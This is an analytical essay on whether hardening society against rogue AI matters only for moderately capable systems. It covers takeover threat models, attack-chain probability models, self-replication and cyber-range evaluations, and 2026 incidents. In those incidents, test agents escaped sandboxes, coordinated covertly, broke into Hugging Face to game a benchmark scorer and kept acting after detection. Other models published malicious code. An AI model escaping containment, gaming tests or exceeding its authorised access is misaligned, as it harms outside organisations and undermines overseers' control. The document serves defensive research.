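# Whether societal resilience matters only against moderately capable rogue AI

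## The claim and the terms it uses

Societal resilience to AI is the ability of society, outside the company that develops an AI system, to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm from AI. Hardening is the part of resilience that makes attacks more difficult in advance. For example, software companies patch their products, DNA synthesis companies screen orders for dangerous sequences, and utilities protect the power grid. Most of these measures began as protection against criminals, terrorists and accidents. Researchers now ask whether they would also protect people from a rogue AI, which is an AI system that acts against the wishes of its developers and society and outside their control.

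Some people who expect rogue AI doubt that hardening society would help for long. They argue that a system of modest ability could not take over the world even if nobody had prepared for it, and that a system far cleverer than any human would get around any preparations. Hardening would then matter only against systems between those two levels. They fear takeover, meaning that one or more AI systems lastingly take away humans' power to decide their own future.

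### Three bands of capability

The argument divides AI systems into three bands. The bottom band contains systems too weak to take over. Such a system could still empty bank accounts or shut down a hospital's computers, and hardening would reduce the damage, but humans would stay in charge with or without it. The upper limit of this band is disputable. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, that AIs with roughly human abilities would be dangerous enough if they came to outnumber humans, held more resources and worked together. If he is right, AIs can move out of the bottom band by growing in number, even if they don't become more intelligent.

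A limited rogue AI can do real damage, but humans can still foresee, detect or stop its plans. Hardening should count most against this kind of AI. It may fail or give itself away if it has to break into a secured data centre for computing power, or order a pathogen's DNA by post when such orders are checked. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives some reasons why an AI might move against humanity despite such poor odds. A system that expects its developer to shut it down may prefer a small chance of success to certain defeat. It may also want something less than the whole world, or overrate its chances.

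A strongly superhuman AI is far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, including strategy, hacking, science and persuasion. An attack route is a way for a rogue AI to gain power or do harm, such as through hacking, a pathogen, money, persuasion or robots. Defenders can close the attack routes they think of. According to the argument, a strongly superhuman AI would use one that nobody had thought of or that nobody could close.

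The claim can be drawn as a hump-shaped curve on a graph, with the AI's capability on the horizontal axis and the amount by which hardening lowers the chance of a successful takeover on the vertical axis. The curve starts near zero, rises for limited rogue AI and falls back to near zero for strongly superhuman AI. The middle window is the range of capability, and the stretch of time, that the hump covers. Hardening matters only inside this window by definition, since the window is where hardening changes whether a takeover succeeds. The disagreement is about whether the curve falls at all as capability increases, at what level of capability it falls, and how long AI developers will take to reach that level.

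A single scale of capability is a simplification. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses one in *AI for AI safety* (Carlsmith 2025), but concedes in the discussion below the essay that it hides many dimensions. A system might be superhuman at hacking and clumsy with robots, which would put it in different bands for different attack routes. The boundaries between bands also move, because Carlsmith asks whether AIs could disempower humanity given the countermeasures in place, and better defences raise the level of capability that a takeover requires.

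### Resilience and the state of it

The definition of resilience above follows Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence with guidance from more than 100 experts. They sort resilience measures by four functions and give examples for several kinds of harm, among them these:

| Function | Against a biological attack | Against a cyberattack |
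|---|---|---|
| Resist | Screening of DNA orders, identity checks on customers | Multi-factor authentication, regular searches for weaknesses |
| Absorb | Contact tracing, quarantine, early detection networks | Separate network segments, automatic shutdown of infected systems |
| Recover | Stockpiles of vaccines, antibiotics and equipment | Restoration from offline backups |
| Adapt | Stronger international biosecurity rules | Incentives for better security, incident reporting |

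Hardening is mostly the first row, with some of the second, since a segmented network also slows an intruder down. (The glossary of the same work has a shorter definition of resilience that omits "resist", which would leave most hardening out of it. The chapter on resilience uses the fuller wording.)

Bengio and colleagues call present efforts "uneven and largely untested". Protocols for responding to a cyberattack are fairly mature, software that detects AI-generated content is at an early stage, and there is little concrete evidence on how well most measures work against harm from AI. Some of the research they cite in favour of resilience comes from disaster planning, climate and health. It applies only in part, because an intelligent attacker, unlike a hurricane, looks for the weakest point in the defences. Cybersecurity is a better precedent because its attackers have always adapted to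 defences, though until recently they were all human.

Resilience work also has little funding. Bengio and colleagues list seed grants of up to £4 million in total from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and a $2 million resilience fund from Microsoft and OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation pledged far more, $25 billion, but technical work on AI resilience is only one of the causes it covers. By comparison, private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. Present defences are thin, but with so little funding, that is weak evidence of how much or how little a serious effort could achieve.

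*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) set out an early framework for such an effort. It describes harm from AI as a chain: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, and an initial harm leads to wider damage. Measures that act on development or spread change the AI itself or who can get it. Adaptation takes the AI and its spread as given and acts on the rest of the chain. Society can avoid the dangerous use by making it harder or less worthwhile, defend against the initial harm, or remedy the damage afterwards. In *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plainer account of the framework, Bernardi gives the example of AI that sends convincing scam emails to steal people's login details. Visible law enforcement deters some scammers, spam filters stop some of the emails, and insurance repays some of the victims.

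For Bernardi and colleagues, resilience is society's capacity to keep adapting in this way. They write largely about people misusing AI, and one of their main reasons for urging adaptation is that governments cannot watch every developer as training gets cheaper. Their example of lost control is people coming to rely on AI for decisions, rather than an AI that fights them. Their framework can cover rogue AI with some adjustments. A rogue AI need not have a "user", as they point out in a footnote. They also mention two ways to deter misuse, making success unlikely and threatening punishment, but it is not obvious how the threat of punishment would deter an AI, since courts cannot jail a program.

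### Alignment and restraint

Hardening is easy to confuse with alignment and restraint, which also lower the risk. Alignment means giving an AI safe aims; Bengio and colleagues define it as the propensity of a system to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. A perfectly aligned AI might be able to take over but would not try. Hardening takes away an AI's options in case alignment has failed. Restraint means slowing, pausing or limiting AI development for safety, so that the dangerous system arrives later or never.

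Carlsmith makes much the same distinctions, using the terms motivation control, option control and capability restraint. He counts hardening as option control at a distance, unlike the monitoring and access limits that a developer applies to its own systems. In practice, these approaches support one another. For example, defences that hold off a rogue AI for a year give people that year to do alignment research or agree on restraint.

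### Rogue AI and takeover

The term "rogue AI" covers cases that pose very different problems for a defender. In one case, a model copies itself out of its developer's data centre and runs on computers it has broken into. It needs processors, electricity and money, and soon people or machines to do physical work. It has to get these from people who would refuse if they knew what they were dealing with. Patched servers leave it fewer places to run, identity checks make it harder to open accounts, and careful DNA manufacturers turn down its orders.

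A model can also be rogue without escaping. Its developer might trust it to write code, run experiments and help train its successor while it secretly works towards aims of its own. It would not need to steal computers or break through a firewall, because it already runs on the developer's computers and has access to its systems. It could weaken the company's safety tests or pass its aims on to the next model. No amount of DNA screening would prevent this, and the people best placed to catch the model work at the company.

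Hardening the outside world thus helps mainly against the escaped copy. It also helps somewhat against the insider, which must eventually act outside the company to take control of power grids or factories, but by then their operators may have given it access. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* describes a takeover in which an AI gradually becomes part of the systems people use and then launches a coordinated strike, and contrasts this with a rapid "blitz" against existing vulnerabilities. Patching removes the vulnerabilities that a blitz would exploit, but not the access that people granted willingly.

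Takeover is also narrower than "loss of control", a common term in policy writing. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s wording for loss of control: AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Only the impossible cases are takeovers in the sense used here, and Gruetzemacher notes that they need not end in extinction. He also separates adversarial loss of control, in which an AI deliberately undermines humans, from accidental kinds, such as a society depending on AI so heavily that it can no longer switch it off. The argument about hardening concerns the adversarial kind.

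### The main positions

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that even a massive hardening effort "probably wouldn't help much" against superintelligence (*If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). Carlsmith thinks the best opportunity comes earlier, in a "sweet spot" where AIs can do a great deal of defensive work but cannot yet overpower humanity.

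Others think that some defences could hold at any level of capability. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater, who work with the research organisation RAND, hypothesise that safeguards based on physical and mathematical limits could do this. Gruetzemacher builds on their work and argues that security engineering can make an otherwise impossible recovery possible, though extremely costly. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, believes that defence can keep pace if people develop protective technology before harmful technology.

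Another position puts less weight on the defences themselves than on their consequences. On this view, the early rogue systems are decisive, because delay gives people time to act and exposure gives them a reason to. Exposure here means detecting a rogue AI and having evidence good enough to convince people who can act on it.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Carlsmith also expects that removing an AI's options will not be enough on its own against superintelligence, though he does not think this is totally obvious. Vermeer and Heitzenrater hope to deny, delay and expose hostile actions, but they do not promise a perfect defence. The value of delay depends on how people use the time.

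### When and whether

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that extra time can be significant, but only if humanity uses it to change course. A defence is decisive if it changes whether a takeover ever happens, not just when.

A defence that defeats one attack may still not be decisive, because another may follow. Suppose, as an illustration, that rogue AIs attempt a takeover one after another, each with a 10% chance of success. The probability that humans remain in charge is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, after ten attempts, and about 0.5% after fifty. If hardening halves each attempt's chance of success to 5%, these probabilities rise to about 60% and 8%. Hardening therefore gains a lot of time, but if the attempts never stop, one eventually succeeds. This example also favours the defenders, because it ignores the likelihood that later systems will be more capable.

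The outcome changes if the attempts stop, because people have learned to align AI or have agreed not to build the dangerous kind. It also changes if defences improve so quickly that the chances of success, added up over all future attempts, stay small. Anyone who thinks hardening is decisive therefore has to explain how people will use the extra time to stop the attempts, or why defences will keep improving quickly enough against every later system. Those who think it only delays a takeover have to explain why neither will happen.

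## How hardening stops or slows a limited rogue AI

An escaped rogue AI needs processors, money, and copies of itself in other places in case someone switches one off. It has to stay hidden while it acquires these, and it can do large harm only if it gets a weapon or control of something dangerous. A different group of people can obstruct it at each of these points.

| What the AI needs | What obstructs it | Who operates the obstacle |
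|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Identity and payment checks on new customers | Cloud providers |
| Money | Fraud controls, identity checks on account holders | Banks, payment companies, cryptocurrency exchanges |
| Copies that keep running | Patched software, separated networks | Software makers, IT staff wherever there are servers |
| To stay undetected | Monitoring, and staff who act on alerts | Security teams and the firms they hire |
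| A means of large harm | DNA synthesis screening, isolated control systems | DNA manufacturers, utilities |

Some kinds of damage don't require all five. An AI could empty bank accounts without ordering DNA, for example, but a takeover would probably require everything in the table and more.

DNA synthesis screening has become more important as AI has made biological knowledge easier to get. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that non-experts who used AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Models still struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would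 help novices make biological weapons. A rogue AI might have no such safeguards, but it would still need physical material and someone to handle it. Knowledge alone can't replace that material, so screening by DNA manufacturers would still obstruct the AI.

METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, considered a similar list of needs in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* in November 2024. It found no decisive barrier to rogue AIs multiplying to a large scale. No model could do this at the time, so METR based its judgement on research and conversations with experts. Hardening may still help, because a barrier can make large-scale replication much less likely without being decisive.

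### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI has a 60% chance of meeting each of the five needs, and that these chances are independent. It then has a 0.6⁵ = 7.8% chance of meeting all five. If people harden defenses around one need so well that the AI has only a 6% chance of meeting it, the chance of meeting all five falls to 0.78%, a tenth of what it was. In this model the reduction is the same whichever need they choose, so they can harden the cheapest one and leave the other four as they are.

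A program can try again. If each try has a 0.78% chance of success, the probability that at least one of a hundred tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.0078)^100, or about 54%. This assumes that the tries are independent and that nobody notices the failures.

The result is very different if people do notice. Let p be the chance that a try succeeds, and d the chance that a failed try leads people to find the AI and shut down its whole campaign. Each try then succeeds, fails and ends the campaign, or fails unnoticed and lets the AI try again. An AI that keeps trying eventually succeeds or is shut down, and the probability that it succeeds is p / (p + (1 − p)d). With d at 10%, this formula gives the following probabilities.

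| | A hundred tries, no detection | 10% chance that a failed try ends the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| No step hardened | Over 99.9% | 46% |
| One step hardened | 54% | 7% |

The AI has a roughly even chance of success against either measure alone, but only about a one in fourteen chance against both. The barrier makes the AI fail more often, and each failure is another opportunity to catch it. Detecting the AI after a failed attempt therefore matters as much as the barrier.

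Even 10% may be hard to achieve, because to end the campaign someone has to recognise that the failed attempts belong together, warn the other targets and find the computers the AI is running on. If a bank blocks a suspicious account and tells nobody, the AI loses that account but can go to the next bank. The people in the table work for different companies, in different countries, and most of them are looking for fraud or hackers rather than for an AI. Arrangements for sharing incident reports raise d without strengthening any single barrier.

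The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the tries succeed or fail independently. Thousands of organisations run the same operating systems and use the same few cloud providers, so a flaw in one product can expose all of them. Suppose the 6% at the hardened step is instead the chance that the barrier has a flaw that lets the AI through everywhere, and that otherwise it has no flaw. The chance that at least one of a hundred tries succeeds is then only about 6%, rather than 54%. But if the flaw exists, about thirteen of the hundred succeed, because the AI still has to get through the other four steps at 60% each. In this example, shared software makes a breach less likely but much worse if it happens. That could make a takeover more likely, since a takeover would need many successes at about the same time.

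Steps can share a weakness too. If the same false identity satisfies both the bank and the cloud provider, the AI effectively faces four steps instead of five, and its chance of success rises from 7.8% to 13%. An AI can also learn from failed attempts and do better on later ones. But shared software can help defenders, because a software maker that learns of a flaw from one failed attack can send the same patch to all its customers.

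The chain also assumes that the AI has only one way to meet each need. An AI that can't pass a cloud provider's checks might run on computers it has broken into, and if that is as easy as opening an account used to be, hardening the cloud achieves nothing. Defenders therefore have to harden the substitutes too, or at least ensure that the AI's remaining options are slow and have little capacity.

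### Tests of self-replication

AISI's *RepliBench* uses 20 families of tasks to measure whether an AI could copy itself across the internet. It divides the problem into four capabilities: obtaining the model's own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), obtaining money or computing power, copying itself onto new computers, and keeping its access to them. Preventing the first is mostly up to the developer. But anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so only outside defences remain. AISI estimated that open models were only four to eight months behind the best closed ones in 2025.

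AISI ran the tasks in a sealed environment, with simulated versions of outside services where possible. The tasks included signing up for a cloud account with email and text-message verification, and passing a simple version of a bank's identity check. In the first results, from 2025, models were good at using cloud providers' websites and handling cryptocurrency, and had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money. They failed the identity check completely, and had trouble with the more realistic defences around model weights and with setting up copies that would keep running. AISI concluded that such models would struggle to use the traditional financial system without human help, but expected the identity check to become much less of an obstacle as image generation improved.

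The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. If tries are independent, a model needs only a 6.7% success rate per try to reach even odds over ten. Ten tries are a reasonable test for an AI that can retry without being noticed, but the score overstates the danger where a single failure alerts the security team.

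AISI reported in December 2025 that the highest success rate on 11 of the 20 evaluations had risen from under 5% for a model from early 2023 to over 60% for two models by that summer. (This 60% is an average over simplified tasks, so it is not comparable to the 60% per real step in the worked example.) The models did best at the early stages, obtaining computing power and money, and worst at copying themselves and staying in place. AISI judged them unlikely to succeed under real conditions, where a model would have to complete several actions in sequence undetected. It had also seen no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate.

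RepliBench thus contains some of the barriers in the table but leaves out the people watching them. A model that cannot do the component tasks probably cannot replicate, but one that can do them all might still fail to replicate. The results may also understate what models can do. AISI saw models claim to have finished tasks they had not begun, or refuse to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated, so some failures may reflect unwillingness more than inability. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

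Tests in 2026 came closer to the whole sequence. Palisade Research had models hack into remote computers and copy their own weights onto them. The leading models' success rate rose from 6% to 81% within a year, according to *AI Agents Can Self-Replicate Across Networks. Here's What the Data Actually Shows* (Basckeira, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6, from the AI company Anthropic, reached 81%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 33%, as did a smaller Qwen model running on a single processor. The Qwen result may be more worrying, because a model that small could run undetected on more machines. These rates measure breaking in and copying, and give little evidence about whether a copy could pay for its own computing or last for months once people were looking for it.

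In October 2026 Anthropic tested replication on cheap household devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. Small models, with under 30 billion parameters, could carry out the individual steps but struggled to complete the sequence, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, as the arithmetic predicts for a model that is fairly good at each step. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the sequence in simplified tests from which Anthropic had removed some security steps. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records critics' objections that the experiments were too simple, that the controlling model ran on a different computer, and that this is not self-replication. The second objection matters for defence because, if a model somewhere else makes the decisions, people can stop the spread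 by finding and switching off the computer it runs on. Anthropic is concerned about a later stage, in which the models run on the devices themselves and there is no single computer to switch off.

A rogue AI shut out of cloud providers could run on household devices such as television boxes instead. These devices need no cloud account, and people don't monitor them for intruders. But they have little computing power, and Anthropic expects AIs running on them to spread slowly. Strict checks at cloud providers could therefore be useful even if they only push a rogue AI onto worse machines, as long as manufacturers start to secure those machines too.

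### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI also measures hacking on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. An attack on it takes 32 steps and ends with the theft of data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a 2026 paper, groups these steps into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

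Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the cyber range The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's April 2026 report *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average across all ten attempts, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's later *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. It also reports that the newer Mythos Preview solved a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower focuses on the equipment that runs industrial plant. The earlier version had failed on this range, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computers before reaching that equipment.

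If the 32 steps were equally difficult and independent, a model would need roughly a 96.3% chance of success at each step to finish 3 times in 10, and 98.4% to finish 6 times in 10, so an improvement of about two percentage points per step would double its success rate. Long chains therefore protect well against an unreliable attacker but poorly against a reliable one. An attacker that succeeds at each of five steps 98% of the time gets through all five in 90% of its tries. A single strong barrier that lets through 6% of tries caps success for the whole chain at 6%, however good the AI is at the other steps, but it is difficult to keep that rate at 6% as the AI improves.

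The Last Ones had almost none of the obstacles that hardening is supposed to provide. AISI describes the network as small and weakly defended, and the models began with access to it. The network had no active defenders or defensive software, and models were not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. In the calculation above, d was zero. AISI therefore said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems.

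Eight months later AISI published results from Zero Energy, a better-defended network that simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The network has three separate sections, a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that blocks suspicious activity automatically. AISI did not deliberately include a route for attackers. The models started with no login details and had to gain administrative control of the research section.

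According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. A fault in AISI's infrastructure cut GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally restrict these models' use for hacking, so the results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* show what the models can do, which is more relevant to a rogue AI than what a member of the public could get from them.

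At face value, the same protections completely stopped one model and did nothing to stop its successors, as one would expect if hardening stops being useful once models become capable enough. But there are reasons for caution. A mistake in the network's setup gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so the outer defences were barely tested. AISI had also turned off a set of Windows protections that did not work in the simulation, and the software had no patches from September 2026 onwards. And because Zero Energy differs from The Last Ones in several ways at once, nobody can tell how much of GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is due to the hardening. Running the same models on the same network with and without each protection would give a better answer.

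Peter Haigh, a senior technologist at the NCSC, nevertheless thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said the test gives no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. The network had no security team, and no human or AI responded to incidents while the models worked, so the test doesn't show whether a team would have caught them. In April AISI had said it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, but Zero Energy had only the automatic part of this.

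The low cost of a run suggests that much depends on that missing team. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At the lower price, a hundred runs would cost under $17,000, so money would hardly limit the number of attempts. Defenders would have to limit it by noticing the attacks. In a typical run they would have most of a day to do so, if the attack left traces they could recognise, but the newer model took little more than a third as long as the older one.

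By the same reasoning, Haigh advises companies to disconnect systems that don't need internet access, fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, monitor continuously, and practise isolating and restoring the machines an intruder has reached. He says only the urgency of these measures is new. The same kind of model that carries out attacks can do some of this work. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI's engineers used frontier models to search their own research platform for setup mistakes. Old systems that nobody can patch or monitor are a harder problem, and Haigh advises taking them offline.

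## What outside defences did in the AI break-ins of 2026

AISI's simulated networks had no security team. In 2026 AI agents also broke into real organisations, some of which had people and software looking for intruders. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by running commands, reading the results and choosing the next step. Most of these break-ins began when agents being tested for hacking ability attacked targets outside the test. The break-ins give some evidence of which outside defences stop an AI, which detect it and which miss it.

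### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes, sealed environments meant to have no direct internet access, and without the safeguards that normally restrict its models' use for hacking. The models could still fetch software from an internal store, which ran on a product called Artifactory. They exploited flaws in Artifactory and reached the public internet on 8 July.

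In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reconstructed what the agents did next. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 discovered they could leave messages for one another in the software store. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

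The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI found that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate the secret codes that counted as proof of success, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for getting the codes the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' search for solutions. The scorer did not read transcripts, so the agents could have passed by submitting the codes they already had.

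On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' login details that had leaked online, and posted them for the other agents. Early on Saturday 11 July, the same agent uploaded a malicious dataset that made a Hugging Face server reveal confidential data, including credentials for internal systems. By about 16:00 UTC agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. Less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level control across several clusters (groups of linked servers). They also copied four private code repositories.

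### What stopped or noticed the agents

The agents encountered defences at Hugging Face and at the cloud company Modal, where they used a customer's program as a base. OpenAI and Wijk et al. describe many of these defences. The IT company noze gives further details in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), its summary of the timeline that Hugging Face released on 27 July.

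| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Bot checks at Hugging Face | Turned some agents away |
| Approval for access to private datasets | Let a few agents in and kept others waiting |
| Passwords and access tokens | Failed, because working ones had leaked |
| Checks on uploaded datasets | Failed, because they did not cover the methods the agents used |
| Separation between Modal's customers | Held, although agents took over one customer's program |
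| Limits on internal accounts | Stopped one agent, but a setup mistake gave others administrator access |
| Monitoring at Hugging Face | Produced alerts, but staff did not connect them in time |
| Replacing credentials and cutting network access | Removed the remaining agents on 13 July |

The bot checks worked, and OpenAI saw no agent open a new account. But the agents no longer needed new accounts once they could use other people's accounts, whose passwords anyone could have found. Modal's customer had likewise left its program open to the internet without a login. The agents gained full control inside that program's container, but Modal confirmed that they did not breach its own platform or the isolation between customers.

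Monitoring nearly made a large difference. According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security systems produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised their priority, so the signals were not connected while it was under way. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits AI software that sorts the company's security alerts with linking the signals and revealing the compromise. Both accounts can be true if the software linked the signals late. The agents' last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after Hugging Face had cut their network access. That was about 57 hours after the server first leaked confidential data, and 46 hours after agents began running commands.

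Much of the delay fell on a weekend. Hugging Face lists among its repairs a system that alerts a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that its earlier arrangements were slower. The agents gained administrator access across several clusters nearly seven hours after their first commands, so a team that responded within six hours would have faced a much smaller intrusion, even with every other defence unchanged.

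Hugging Face also deserves only part of the credit for ending the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that a large fraction of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment, at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. By early that day, all eleven agents they identified as the main coordinators had gone. They don't know why, but suspect that some outside process killed the runs. The attack was already shrinking when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents, but it was still doing harm. By noze's daily figures, about 28% of the recorded actions took place on 12 and 13 July, and the agents were still collecting passwords and private data.

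With the help of AI agents, Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from records of more than 17,000 actions, which took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the attack commands because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers. It now advises other organisations to have such a model ready before an attack.

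### Tracing the attack to OpenAI

Hugging Face could remove the agents from its systems, but on 16 July it did not know which model they used. In the earlier calculation's terms, it had stopped one attempt but not the whole campaign, because the agents were running on somebody else's computers.

OpenAI had two earlier chances to stop the agents. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning its internal network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and noticed the improvised message board, but the on-call team advised that the run could continue. On 5 July another alert led staff to discover that agents had gained administrator control of the software store. OpenAI took the store offline, blocked the flaw and restarted tests on 7 July, before the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents understood that the agents were communicating. Both alerts came before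 any agent had entered Hugging Face's internal systems, so stopping the tests for longer might have prevented the attack.

After Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI contacted it on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. An alert about OpenAI's own systems on 19 July led it to discover its own role. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack, and its own investigation had found the same outside account and the address of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies the exchange about the credentials as the moment OpenAI learned that it was responsible.

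OpenAI identified its own agents as the source nine days after the first leak at Hugging Face, and made the link public on 21 July. Hugging Face, the outside defender, had noticed the attack at least a week before OpenAI knew of its own part in it. Hugging Face's records also helped to trace the attack, because the two companies could compare their findings. If Hugging Face had missed the attack, it might have first learned of it from OpenAI.

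The delay mattered because the agents carried on inside OpenAI. On 19 July agents running on a different internal model found keys left over from the earlier activity, regained administrator access to the software store and then took control of part of OpenAI's cloud systems. OpenAI reported that by 23 July it had shut down all work with the research model's family, but it then found one more version and shut it down on 29 July. Even a developer that knows what it is looking for and has full access to its own data centres can need more than a week to find every running version of a model.

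### The other break-ins

Across 122 runs in AISI's own tests, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions, all of them in 10 runs, or about one run in twelve. If the runs were independent, the underlying rate of runs with unsanctioned actions was probably between 4% and 14%, though it may be quite different for other models and tasks. In one case, an agent submitted malicious code to a software project, and the project's human maintainer reviewed and rejected it before it could reach users. Such a review can work even if the reviewer doesn't know that an AI wrote the code.

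Anthropic's models got further. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three organisations during tests that it had set up incorrectly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems, through PyPI, a public library that lets people publish code before anyone has reviewed it. The contrast with the AISI case suggests that a human reviewer can be a useful barrier, but most software reaches its users without such a review.

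The earliest of these breaches happened in April, three to four months before Anthropic disclosed them. Anthropic must have learned of them before announcing them, so detection took at most that long. Security Arsenal (2026), a security company's blog, reports that in September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. In all four cases the public learned of the breach from the developer. The victims may still have noticed an intruder and kept quiet, or never discovered that it was an AI.

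OpenAI was also slow to learn of a case in Australia. In June, its AI accessed a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this about two months later, in August, and reported it to the Australian government in September. An AI that wanted to use its access would have had weeks to do so even after its developer knew.

Outside defenders were faster in the two cases where they are known to have acted. The maintainer stopped the malicious code at review, and Hugging Face removed the agents within about two and a half days. In the cases where the known account begins with the developer, the delays lasted months. Four or five incidents are too few to establish that outsiders usually detect an AI sooner, but they do show that a developer can't be relied on to be the first to know what its own agents have done.

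### Old mistakes and new flaws

Several commentators see the Hugging Face attack as a failure of ordinary security and management. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warnings. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) argues that the gaps in monitoring and governance matter at least as much as the agents' skill. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that the lessons for defenders are mostly familiar, and that what was new was the attack's speed and autonomy.

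noze blames three mistakes on Hugging Face's side: an internal account with far too many privileges, a signing key stored where an intruder could read it, and a valid key to the company's private network left where the agents could reach it. The excessive privileges came from a setup error, and a single stolen credential for that account opened several clusters. Exploiting these mistakes doesn't take superhuman ability. On this reading, the attack supports the case for hardening, since ordinary precautions would have blocked some of the agents' most valuable steps.

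Besides relying on mistakes, the agents found at least four previously unknown flaws in Artifactory between 26 June and 13 July. In early July OpenAI blocked one of these flaws, removed the login that all the agents had shared, restricted the requests they could make and started again with an empty store. Within about a day of the restart, agents had reached the internet through another flaw and were leaving messages in a new way. This gives a rough idea of what fixing one flaw achieved. Some of the agents ran on a model that had trained while the earlier message board was in use, so the attacker was unusually well prepared.

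Correcting an account's privileges closes a route permanently unless somebody makes the same mistake again. But patching one flaw in a complicated product may leave many others, and it gains little time against agents that can search for them in parallel. OpenAI therefore recommends several independent controls for each security goal, so that an attacker has to defeat all of them. In the Hugging Face attack, too many controls failed together because one stolen credential satisfied several of them.

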